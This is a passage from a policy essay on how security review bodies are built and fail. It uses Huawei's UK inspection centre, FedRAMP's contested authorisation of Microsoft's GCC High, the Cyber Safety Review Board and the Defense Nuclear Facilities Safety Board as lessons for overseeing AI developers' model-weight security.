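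The wording of the verdict contributed to this. In its summary, the HCSEC Oversight Board gave "limited assurance" that all risks to national security could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term. It explained in its conclusions that the phrase referred to whether the centre could go on supplying useful evidence, not to the security of British networks at the time. An operator deciding whether to buy a base station needs to know which of these the board means. "Limited assurance" also had no agreed consequence, whereas a conditional authorisation would have specified what the operator could install, for how long, and what Huawei had to repair first.

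### What carries over to a domestic AI developer

Huawei was under suspicion because a foreign state might influence it. An American or British AI developer is more likely to be the victim of a foreign state, so it has less reason to mislead inspectors about a backdoor. But it may still be careless or unwilling to pay for repairs, the faults the NCSC actually found at Huawei, so the British experience is relevant despite the difference in nationality.

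Reviewers of an SL5 enclave would face almost the same problem of matching source code to binaries. The signature on code in the enclave shows that the company approved a binary, but not that the binary was built from the source code a reviewer read. Reviewers would need reproducible builds for at least the software that controls access to the weights. A developer could probably arrange this more cheaply before building an enclave than Huawei could for products already in service.

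Huawei sent its source code to a review centre in Banbury, and in 2018 Huawei's own security staff approved the centre's new building for storing all of it. Copying model weights to a review centre would be a mistake, because thieves would have a second place to steal them from. Reviewers can inspect the design, the source code and the site without a copy of the model.

Two sources of pressure on Huawei would be weaker on an AI company. The centre reported Huawei's flaws to operators, who could demand repairs or buy from another supplier. An AI company that keeps its strongest model for internal use both designs and operates the system, so no independent customer would receive the findings. Britain could also exclude Huawei and rely on other suppliers, though operators needed years to replace the equipment. A government that shuts down a domestic developer's data centre harms its own industry,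 and perhaps a supplier it relies on, as American agencies rely on Microsoft's cloud.

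## Approval with questions outstanding: FedRAMP and Microsoft

Federal agencies buy a version of Microsoft's office software called Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, for sensitive but unclassified work. It covers email, online meetings and many other services. In 2020 the government's reviewers asked Microsoft to show where the system encrypts data as it moves between servers. They never received an answer they considered complete, but they authorised the product in December 2024. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reconstructed the dispute in March 2026 from internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Several spoke anonymously, and Microsoft disputes parts of the account.

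### How FedRAMP authorises a cloud service

Federal agencies used to vet cloud services separately and could interpret the same requirement differently. In December 2011 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, set up FedRAMP so that agencies could share one assessment. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for much of the government, runs the programme.

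Providers could seek a provisional authorisation from a Joint Authorization Board or sponsorship from a single agency. FedRAMP's small staff could not keep up with demand, so many agencies did their own reviews. Under agency sponsorship, the provider hires a FedRAMP-accredited third-party assessor, and the agency's authorising official uses the results to decide whether to authorise the service. FedRAMP then checks the whole package before it calls the service authorised. According to FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization SAR Debrief Guidance* (2022), this check typically takes ten working days if the package has no significant faults.

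The agency can use the service before that check. Melinda Rogers, then the Justice Department's deputy chief information officer, authorised GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's public Marketplace then listed the product as "in process", indicating to other agencies that it was on its way to approval. The Justice Department had already adopted the system when the package reached FedRAMP for review in April 2020.

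They had also become stricter. Around that time, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had found that some agency reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had authorised many packages with details missing.

### The missing diagrams

Suppose a Justice Department lawyer emails a list of witnesses to a colleague. Her laptop encrypts the message and sends it to a server, which decrypts it to look for malware and passes it to a second server for storage. If the connection between the servers is unencrypted, an intruder on the provider's network can read the list. The provider could still truthfully say that it encrypts incoming email. A data flow diagram shows each connection and whether encryption protects it.

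FedRAMP asked for diagrams of every service in GCC High. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy. A former reviewer told ProPublica that it left out the points at which the system encrypts and decrypts data. FedRAMP then supplied a template showing the level of detail it expected, but Microsoft's diagrams still fell short, and the review never got past Exchange.

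Microsoft had built its cloud services partly on decades-old code, and people involved in the work said its engineers had struggled to map them. The company rejects one reviewer's comparison of the system to spaghetti, but acknowledges that separating and securing its parts is continuous work. If the engineers could not trace every path, the absence of diagrams was important evidence about the system. Engineers have ordinary ways to check whether a connection is encrypted, so GCC High was not strictly an unresolved design, but the reviewers lacked the map they needed to know which connections to check.

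In the summer of 2023 Chinese state hackers stole emails from senior officials through GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had authorised. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, later investigated the intrusion. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that it supported him in holding Microsoft to the same standard as other providers. That October he ended the review of GCC High, writing that his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions but still could not see the encryption status of all the data flows. Microsoft would have to start again to get an authorisation.

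FedRAMP spent 480 hours on the review over three and a half years, equivalent to twelve weeks of full-time work for one person. The NSA's evaluators sometimes spent more than twelve weeks in training before they judged a single operating system. The former reviewers said much of the delay came from waiting for Microsoft, but FedRAMP also put little labour into reviewing a product of this size.

### What the assessors said in private

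Microsoft's first assessor for GCC High was Coalfire, and another firm, Kratos, replaced it. FedRAMP knew that assessors might hesitate to criticise the companies that paid them, so it encouraged them to share their doubts confidentially. A former reviewer told ProPublica that both firms did so in 2020, saying it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended the product in its official assessment.

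Kratos stands by that recommendation and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP's requirements called for, and that Kratos's talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. Coalfire did not answer questions. Microsoft says it knows of no private warnings and was always responsive. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have pressed Microsoft harder, and it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

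GSA says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual obligations. It says an assessor who finds a problem should record a formal finding so that the provider can fix it. That would be the better procedure, but an assessor who follows it risks losing the client. Under FedRAMP's 2022 guidance, if the assessor did not recommend authorisation, FedRAMP postponed the assessor's briefing to the agency until the provider had done enough to earn a favourable recommendation. This gave the provider time for repairs, but it also meant that officials at these briefings heard only from assessors who favoured approval.

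Confidential warnings helped FedRAMP's reviewers but not agencies that read only the official assessment. FedRAMP could reduce the pressure on assessors by assigning them to providers and collecting the fees itself, so that a firm would not lose its next contract over a harsh report. Assessors would still depend on what the provider showed them. In a separate case, the Justice Department has charged a former Accenture employee with hiding a cloud platform's deficiencies from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal them during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.

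### Why refusal had become costly

A fresh start would have signalled to the market that something was wrong with GCC High. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, asked the Justice Department for help and, according to a Justice official, urged it to "throw around our weight". In December 2023, Bergin met with Conrad and Rogers, who was by then the department's chief information officer. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of Justice and the assessor. Two people who attended told ProPublica that Rogers supported him and criticised FedRAMP's work.

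Rogers had approved the system herself. If FedRAMP refused it and hackers later broke in, she would be the official responsible for a product that the government's specialists had rejected. Moving the department to another service would have been expensive and technically difficult, and Justice considered the cloud an improvement on the old government data centres. She may well have believed that her staff's evaluation was sound. Microsoft hired her in 2025, and she says through the company that the evaluation was rigorous and that FedRAMP improperly dismissed it. Microsoft says her hiring was unrelated to the decisions on GCC High.

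Meanwhile, other agencies had adopted the product, taking Justice's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. The Pentagon required its contractors to use cloud products that met FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing on the basis that it did. When the review stalled, some contractors feared that they were breaking their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

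Each new customer made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse authorisation but added no evidence that the system was secure. Microsoft still wanted the authorisation, and Bergin complained that the delay was holding back sales. But as long as agencies and contractors could buy the product without it, the company could leave the reviewers' questions unanswered and still make sales.

### New rules in July 2024

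While the review was at a standstill, the White House changed how FedRAMP worked. Congress had written the programme into law in December 2022 and created a FedRAMP Board. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), a memorandum from OMB's director, carried out the law. It replaced the 2011 rules and ended the old board's provisional authorisations.

The new Board has up to seven senior officials or experts, whom OMB appoints in consultation with GSA. GSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense must each have at least one member. The Board sets the requirements for authorisation, but Young did not expect its members to take part in decisions about individual services. FedRAMP's director makes those decisions and can authorise a service that has no sponsoring agency.

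In a difficult case, this relies heavily on one director inside GSA. Under the memorandum, FedRAMP had to conduct rigorous reviews and validate providers' "complex architectures and encryption schemes", but also rapidly increase the number of services in the Marketplace. A vote among agencies, like the one on connections to defence networks, might not have produced a stricter decision on GCC High, because several of the voting agencies would have been Microsoft's customers and might have wanted an approval as much as Justice did.

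The memorandum also changed FedRAMP's role after authorisation. FedRAMP should now mainly monitor a provider's process for making changes, and generally let the provider make individual changes without asking first. This lets providers repair flaws quickly, whereas military units have to submit most changes to their cross-domain devices as new requests. This approach works less well when reviewers do not yet understand the provider's system.

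The transition was slow. In September 2024 the House Oversight Committee (2024) asked for a briefing because companies that had been in line for the old board had waited nearly a year for clear guidance. FedRAMP had told at least one of them that, for the time being, it could get authorisation only through a sponsoring agency.

### Authorisation with unknown risks

FedRAMP's new permanent director, Pete Waterman, restarted the GCC High review within about a month of taking the job in the summer of 2024. A new team stopped arguing over diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. It finished reviewing two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team wrote in its summary that there was "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security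 posture". Microsoft says that FedRAMP never sent it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said such language would normally accompany a rejection.

The team also wrote that refusal would affect several agencies already using the product. It judged an authorisation with continued oversight to be "better value", and FedRAMP issued one on 26 December 2024. A cover report listed the deficiencies, said the product carried unknown risks, and advised agencies to study the package carefully and direct questions to Microsoft.

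The law makes that warning hard to act on. Young explains that under the 2022 act, agencies must presume that the security assessment in an authorised package is adequate. An agency can set aside this presumption if it demonstrably needs stronger security or finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient". If it then issues a new authorisation, it must document its reasons. An official who took FedRAMP's warning seriously would therefore have had to challenge a presumption that FedRAMP's own decision had created, and get answers from Microsoft that FedRAMP had not obtained in more than four years.

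The conditions also work only if someone checks them. Microsoft says that it has met them, but later cuts left FedRAMP with few people to verify this. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four agencies and found that the agencies fully monitored only three of them. Most had written plans, but they did not always review the reports that providers sent. The sample is small and GAO withheld the systems' names, so the findings do not show how well agencies monitor GCC High, but they suggest that agency monitoring is an unreliable safeguard when FedRAMP leaves questions open.

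In 2025 Justice officials learned that engineers in China had been helping to service Microsoft's government systems, including GCC High. A department employee said officials found out from an earlier ProPublica investigation. The department barred non-US citizens from such work without a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges that its written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers, but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020. The company has since stopped using them on government systems. FedRAMP's current guidance requires providers to document any nationality requirements for each type of account, or to state that they have none.

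### Was there a standard for the diagrams?

Bergin admits that Microsoft's diagrams always lacked something, but blames FedRAMP for having no standard for them. The company adds that providers had to decide how much detail to show. A diagram could have one arrow between two data centres or thousands of arrows between individual servers, and a reviewer could reject either.

By July 2022 FedRAMP had issued guidance that set a standard for the diagrams' content. Assessors had to validate the encryption of every data flow and data store, and identify which were unencrypted, which used cryptography the government had not validated, and which used validated cryptography. The diagrams had to show this accurately, and the provider had to correct any unclear or incomplete ones before it could be authorised. However, the guidance did not prescribe a drawing format or a level of detail, and it appeared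 two years after the first request. Microsoft's complaint is therefore partly fair, especially for 2020 and 2021.

It is less convincing as an explanation for the whole dispute. FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template, and members of its team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same kind of detail. Kratos's statement that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams is hard to reconcile with Bergin's admission that something was always missing. Most importantly, the 2024 team dropped the diagrams and still could not get enough evidence to judge the system. A better template might have saved months of argument, but it probably would not have changed what the reviewers could find out.

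### What FedRAMP could have done

A reviewer who cannot get an answer must still decide what happens to the system in the meantime. The table lists five options as they might have applied to GCC High.

| Choice | Form it could have taken | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Remove the product from the Marketplace | In 2020, mostly disruption at Justice; by 2024, also at other agencies and defence contractors |
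| Set a deadline | Complete diagrams for Exchange within six months, or the listing ends | A confrontation with Microsoft and Justice if Microsoft missed it |
| Limit use | No new agencies, or only the services already reviewed | Lost sales for Microsoft, and agencies left with older systems for longer |
| Approve with conditions | The authorisation of December 2024 | Agencies take on a risk that nobody has measured, and Microsoft has less reason to answer |
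| Publish a verdict of uncertainty | A public statement that reviewers could not assess the encryption | Damage to Microsoft's sales and a hint to attackers, with no duty on anyone to act |

Conrad's decision in October 2023 was close to a refusal, but it came after the product had spread and did not stop anyone from using it. An early deadline and a limit on new customers would probably have been the least disruptive option. In 2020 Justice could have kept its system running while other agencies waited, and Microsoft would have had a commercial reason to produce the diagrams. FedRAMP would have needed OMB's support, because agency officials made their own decisions about risk.

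FedRAMP stated its uncertainty in the cover report but did not publish the report. It sent the report to agencies with the package, so defence contractors and the public may not have known about it until 2026. The British board's finding of "limited assurance" about Huawei was public, but neither finding placed a duty on buyers.

Young's memorandum formally provides for some of these choices. FedRAMP can note unresolved vulnerabilities on the Marketplace if a provider does not address them in time. With the Board's approval, it can also reopen any authorisation in a special review with a deadline. Agencies can try a new service under a temporary authorisation of up to twelve months, which then ends unless the provider is seeking a full one. This exception would have been a serious weakness in the case of GCC High, which spent most of its time since 2020 in that process, because a time limit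 puts little pressure on a provider that can extend it by remaining under review.

### Replies to the investigation

Lorimer (2026), a corporate vice president at Microsoft, responded for the company in *Built on Trust* on the day the investigation appeared. He called the reporting flawed and said that GCC High was fully authorised after a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". He added that the authorisation included the usual action plans for residual items and that agencies' chief information officers could see the complete package. He is right that FedRAMP often authorises services with work outstanding. But his post does not address the finding that the last team finished reviewing only two services, or the team's lack of confidence in what it could assess.

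GSA did not answer the newsroom's written questions about GCC High but defended the programme in general, saying that it had strengthened governance since 2020. The Justice Department declined to comment, and Congress seems not to have opened a public inquiry. Microsoft has continued to expand its government cloud. In September 2026, *Microsoft Fabric reaches the US government cloud, with general availability from October* (Stan, 2026) reported the addition of the data platform Fabric.

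GSA also described FedRAMP's job more narrowly than the 2024 memorandum had. It told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. The authorisation of GCC High is hard to defend even by that narrower standard, because the reviewers had found that gaps in Microsoft's documentation made it harder for agencies to make informed decisions.

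### Fewer staff and an automated route

FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a yearly budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut its staff and funding in 2025, yet the programme has since issued authorisations at a record pace. Former employees told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. Whatever its powers, a staff this small could not examine many products as complicated as GCC High.

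FedRAMP hopes to use automation to manage its reviews. In March 2025 it announced a new route called 20x, in which providers replace long written descriptions of their security with measurements that software can check. The law firm Wiley's alert *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* says that Congress, OMB and providers had asked for a faster and cheaper process. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that FedRAMP published final rules in June 2026 and opened the route in August. The AI company Perplexity then received the first full certification at Class C, which roughly corresponds to the old moderate level.

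Frequent automatic checks could catch faults that a yearly assessment misses, such as a server that has gone months without an update. They might have exposed the scanning and repair problems that FedRAMP found in 2024, but they would help less with the missing diagrams. A provider might report that 99.9% of its listed connections are encrypted, but the figure is reassuring only if the list is complete, and Microsoft's reviewers could not establish what belonged on it. The 20x route also does not yet cover products like GCC High. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reported in early November 2026 that nearly 100 products had entered the process, but FedRAMP had not yet issued a 20x certification at Class D, the successor to the old high level.

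## Powers, members, money and tenure

FedRAMP could have refused Microsoft's product, but it was short of staff and several agencies already depended on the product. A review body's founders can prepare for such difficulties by deciding in advance what it may order, who sits on it, who pays for it and how easily a government can close it. Two American boards were set up very differently. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) investigated computer intrusions under a presidential order until a single memo removed all its members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) still operates under a detailed statute, but only one of its five seats is filled, and the department it oversees is withholding information.

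### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022. It was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. A senators' letter published by Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity* (2025) describes 20 standing members from government and industry, and others who joined for particular inquiries. Members needed strong technical or professional expertise, whatever their politics. According to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, they served as volunteers and had no regulatory or enforcement authority. They also could not compel anyone to give evidence and investigated only after an incident.

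The board completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and the 2023 theft of officials' emails from Microsoft Exchange Online. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) reports that the Exchange hackers, who had links to China, got into the mailboxes of the commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. They kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

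In its 2024 report, the CSRB concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. The company did not notice that its most important cryptographic secrets had been compromised until a customer alerted it. The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said it needed an overhaul. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and said the company was acting on every recommendation addressed to it.

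A board without legal powers had therefore persuaded one of the world's largest companies to admit fault, but the circumstances helped. The public knew about the theft, the victims included senior officials, and Microsoft would have looked worse if it had refused to cooperate. A company with an unresolved design but no known break-in faces much less pressure, so the Microsoft report is weak evidence that an advisory board could persuade it to change that design.

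The mixed membership drew criticism over conflicts of interest. Members included a vice president of Google, a co-founder of CrowdStrike and an executive from SentinelOne, three companies that compete with Microsoft in some markets. Such a member might be too harsh on a competitor, learn its secrets during an inquiry, or avoid proposing an investigation of his own employer. Smith's acceptance of the findings suggests that rivalry did not distort the Microsoft report much, though he had little to gain by arguing. His acceptance is not evidence of whether conflicts of interest influenced which incidents the board chose not to examine.

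### Dismissal during an inquiry

In December 2024 the CSRB announced an inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked hacking campaign. The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board* reports that the hackers had entered the networks of at least nine major American telecoms companies. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. His memo gave "eliminating the misuse of resources" as a reason and allowed the members to reapply.

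CyberScoop's *Removal of Cyber Safety Review Board members sparks alarm from cyber pros* records the arguments on both sides. Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee, noted that an official of the previous administration had appointed the members, and said the new leadership should decide the board's future. The committee's senior Democrat, Bennie Thompson, feared that the president would fill the board with loyalists. JD Work, a professor at the National Defense University, objected that the board had weakened itself by examining an intrusion that was still under way. Waiting would have let officials remove the intruders first, but the intruders were still inside some networks about six months after the government began investigating, so a board that waited for them to leave might never have started.

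The inquiry stopped. In April 2025, Green suggested that a congressional committee take over the board's work, and in May four Democratic senators asked for the board to be restored. On 20 November 2026, Rosenzweig (2026) wrote in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the country still had no such board. He wanted one to investigate that week's computer failures, which had affected Microsoft Outlook, air traffic and a classified network at the NSA.

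A bill proposed by Senator Ed Markey would create a partial replacement by statute, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The board would examine attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, with the power to subpoena witnesses and its own engineers and malware analysts. It could also investigate near misses, but its main work would still begin after something had gone wrong. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to one party. The DNFSB has almost the same membership rules, so its recent history shows what could happen to Markey's board.

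### A safety board with powers set out in law

During the Cold War, the plants that made American nuclear weapons put production ahead of safety. The government both owned and regulated them, much as an AI developer today both runs its systems and certifies their security. Congress responded in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an agency independent of the Department of Energy. It oversees physical safety at about 100 facilities, where the dangers include fires, spills and accidental nuclear reactions. Unlike security reviewers, its inspectors don't have to outwit a foreign state that hides its methods. But founders of a security review body have to decide, as Congress did, what outsiders can demand from a secretive organisation.

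According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the board has about 110 staff, about 65% of them in technical positions. Inspectors stationed at five of the ten sites report weekly, and engineers responsible for the other five report monthly. The board publishes these reports. It cannot fine the department or order a plant to close.

The board can comment on a plant while it is still being designed. The designers of a plutonium facility at Savannah River in South Carolina had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before radiation reached them. The board pointed out that the designs of other plutonium facilities did not rely on this assumption, and asked the department for a written report and a briefing. A security reviewer would similarly ask why one office trusts another.

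The department must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, staff and information. Congress strengthened this wording from "ready access" in an amendment recorded in the U.S. Code. It also said access must not depend on the hazard category the department assigns to a facility. Without that rule, the department could have kept inspectors out of a building by rating it low-risk. The board must report to Congress twice a year any written request for information that the department has refused.

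The board's strongest power is to issue formal recommendations. According to DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations*, the Energy Secretary may accept or reject a recommendation in whole or in part. The table gives the time limits in the U.S. Code (2023) and related provisions.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The board sends the Secretary a draft | At least 30 days before the formal recommendation |
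| The Secretary accepts or rejects the published recommendation in writing | 45 days, with up to 45 more if the board agrees |
| If the board reaffirms or revises a rejected recommendation, the Secretary makes a final decision and publishes the reasons | 30 days after the board's notice |
| The Secretary sends the board a plan for whatever he has accepted | 90 days after the decision |
| The department completes the plan, or tells Congress why it is late | One year after sending the plan |

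If the Secretary accepts a recommendation immediately and everyone takes the full time allowed, with no extensions, the work should finish about 45 + 90 + 365 = 500 days after publication.

### What happened to Recommendation 2020-1

In 2020 the board recommended that the department tighten its own rules, because ambiguous requirements could lead different plants to protect workers and the public inconsistently. The department accepted the recommendation and wrote a plan with 17 milestones. It completed 11 of them before October 2024, as the Department of Energy (2026) told Congress in its annual report.

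The most important of the others was a new nuclear safety order. Specialists from industry, the department and the board had helped to draft it, and the department was due to issue it on 27 December 2024. In May 2025 the department said it could not estimate when it would finish the order and two related standards, because it did not yet understand the effects of its reorganisation. The board's remaining member, Lee (2026), told Congress in January that the department had not proposed a revised plan, although it had a procedure for doing so. In July the work was still unfinished, about six years after the recommendation.

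The board closed a 2019 recommendation about hazards at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas after the department reported on how well its measures had worked. The department rejected another recommendation from that year, about tritium (a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons) at Savannah River. The board then asked for yearly reports on safety improvements there, but did not receive the one due in April 2026.

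The duty to reply let Congress distinguish recommendations the Secretary had openly rejected from those the department had accepted but not carried out, though it did not guarantee repairs in any of these cases. A company could leave that distinction unclear by not responding to the CSRB's advice.

### One member out of five

The DNFSB has not had all five members since 2017. It needs three for a quorum and had fewer from October 2023 to July 2024. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports that the board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. The acting chair's term ended that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*).

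A reform contributed to this. In 2018 outside assessors found that quarrels among members had damaged the board's work and its staff's morale, and Congress then generally barred members from staying after their terms ended, except to preserve a quorum. In October 2025 there was no quorum to preserve, so the acting chair had to leave. Under the board's law, as reproduced in the Department of Energy's *DNFSB legislation*, the president has 180 days after a term expires to nominate a successor or explain the delay to a Senate committee. Seats have remained empty despite this requirement, and in November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) described the White House as still failing to nominate enough members.

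After a year without a quorum, the board can no longer issue formal recommendations or hold hearings, and can give only non-binding advice. The Secretary could always reject a recommendation, so the main practical loss is that he no longer has to respond with published reasons. The staff can still inspect plants and write reports.

### Access denied

In January 2026, Lee told Congress that the department had delayed some requests but had not formally refused any. One delayed request concerned fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada. The board's staff tried for five months to discuss it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons sites. Meanwhile, NNSA leaders conditionally approved an exemption from fire safety requirements, although their own experts had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable.

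On 10 March, the department's leaders issued new instructions on dealing with the board. By the end of June, the department had explicitly refused eight requests. Lee (2026) told Congress in July that the board's access problems were the most significant in its history. The NNSA had excluded the board's staff from a regular safety call between its sites and blacked out parts of reports from Nevada. It had also withheld expert reviews supporting two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex. The Secretary had not answered the board's letter of 29 April about the refusals. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported in late November that the board still lacked full access in Nevada.

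In the department's defence, it gave the board more than 3,000 documents in the year to September 2025, though that was before the March instructions. The NNSA said some of the refused material concerned facilities outside the board's remit or decisions the agency had not yet made. Officials need room to argue before they decide, but a reviewer who sees only final decisions sees them too late to influence the design. A charter for a security review body should therefore explicitly grant access to drafts and planning meetings, and should not let the reviewed organisation alone decide what is outside the body's remit.

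The loss of the quorum may have contributed to the refusals. Some DNFSB officials had warned GAO that the department might take an incomplete board less seriously. But before 2021 the board had enough members and still struggled to get information. In 2026 the department was also rewriting its safety rules and increasing weapons production, and it may have refused a full board too.

### Advise, require a reply, certify or forbid

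A body's founders can choose from four main powers, each with a typical kind of failure.

| Power | What speaks for it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Quick to set up, and people may speak more freely to reviewers who cannot punish them | Nobody acts on the advice or has to explain why |
| Require a reply | A named official must give reasons that others can judge | The official accepts recommendations but the work misses its deadlines |
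| Certify | Many buyers can rely on one examination | Reviewers approve a system they do not understand because customers already depend on it |
| Forbid | Operation cannot start until the reviewers agree | Exemptions multiply, or operators find a route that needs no approval |

A review body can use different powers for different decisions. In the example of the two offices, reviewers might advise on the choice of encryption device, require a written reply to their doubts about how far one office trusts the other, and forbid the offices from sending the most sensitive files over the link. DSAWG already has a comparable power to refuse connections to defence networks.

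The right to forbid is most valuable when the harm is irreversible, because a reply that arrives after a theft is of little use. It is also the hardest power to use well on an unresolved design, since the reviewers cannot prove they are right. If they are too cautious, they may block a useful system for years and never learn that it would have been safe. When they refuse a design, they should at least have to give written reasons and say what evidence would change their minds.

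### Executive order or statute

An executive order can set up a review board quickly. The CSRB began work within about a year of Biden's order and published its report on Microsoft two years after that. An order may be the only option for a government that needs reviewers this year, because a bill like Markey's can spend years in Congress or never pass. But the next administration can undo an order just as quickly, and the CSRB had no legal protection when the memo arrived.

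A statute makes a review body harder to abolish suddenly, but it does not ensure that a president will fill its seats. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, also has a statute, but it lost its quorum early in Trump's second term when he fired its Democratic members. Brookings notes that the one remaining member could still issue her own report or a staff report, but the board could not issue one as a body.

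The end of a body created by order is easy to see, and the press reported the CSRB's within days. A statutory body can fail more gradually, as vacancies build up, replies stop coming and documents arrive with pages redacted. The law that creates it should therefore say what the staff may do without a quorum. The DNFSB's inspectors can still publish their observations, but nobody at the agency can issue a formal recommendation, which would set a deadline for a reply. A law could let the senior technical official issue temporary findings that require a reply, subject to confirmation when the board regains its quorum.

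### Fixed terms and removal

Fixed terms let members give an unwelcome opinion without worrying about reappointment next month. If the terms are staggered, a new government cannot replace all the members at once when their terms expire. But these advantages disappear if the president can fire members without consequence. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides labour disputes, has staggered five-year terms. *NLRB Has a Quorum* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the board lost its quorum when one member was fired in January 2025 and regained it only in January 2026. Its regional offices continued some investigations and elections in the meantime, because that work did not need the members' votes.

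Slow appointments can be as damaging as dismissals. At the DNFSB, a new member's term begins when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty. The most recently confirmed member took office nearly two years into a five-year term, so the seat will be filled for only about three years out of five. If all five seats were filled 60% of the time, independently of one another, the chance of having at least three members would be

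10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

The board would then lack a quorum almost a third of the time. The actual share may be higher, because a president who neglects one vacancy is likely to neglect others. Between October 2023 and November 2026, the DNFSB had no quorum for about 31 of 37 months.

Founders could start each term on the day the member takes office, and let members stay until their successors arrive. But a president could then keep a compliant member indefinitely by nominating no successor. A limit of two extra years would reduce that risk and still cover most delays in confirmation.

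Another approach is to let several outside organisations choose members, so that no single official can empty the board. This protects the board only if the organisation under review cannot change the nomination rules. For decades, local groups nominated their own representatives to an advisory board on the clean-up of the Hanford nuclear site in Washington state. Cary reports in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that the Department of Energy took away their power to nominate in 2026, and that the White House was to choose 20 members from 25 applicants. The department said it wanted to give people living near the site more influence, while critics said it was removing those who challenged it.

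### Who pays

Legislatures can fund a body from general taxation through an appropriation. This makes it financially independent of the companies it reviews and accountable to elected politicians. The same politicians can cut its budget when it annoys them or when they want savings, and the first effects may be longer queues and shallower reviews. FedRAMP's staff cuts in 2025 illustrate the risk. A funded body can also lack members. In 2025 the DNFSB could still pay about 110 people while most of its members' seats were empty.

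Under direct payment, the company whose system is under review pays for the review, as Huawei did for its British inspection centre. This saves taxpayers money, and a company that wants a quick decision has a reason to pay for enough reviewers. But a company that can withhold the money can punish a harsh finding. A report softened to keep a client may be hard to detect, because it looks like a favourable report on a good system.

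A levy is a compulsory charge that the law sets for a whole group of companies, so an AI developer could not reduce its bill by complaining about its reviewers. Suppose a review body has 40 specialists who each cost $300,000 a year, or $12 million in total. If five developers shared this equally, each would pay $2.4 million a year, about 3% of the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

With only five companies paying the levy, the body would lose a fifth of its income if one closed or moved abroad, unless the other four paid more. The companies could also lobby together for a lower rate. A reserve worth a year's spending would give the body time to adjust, and the legislature could set the rate for several years at a time. With these safeguards, a levy seems better than either alternative for a body that reviews a few rich companies, though it still needs a legislature willing to pass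 it.

The CSRB used a fourth method. Its private-sector members were volunteers, so their employers in effect donated the members' time. This was cheap, but only companies that could spare senior staff could take part.

### Full-time staff or part-time experts

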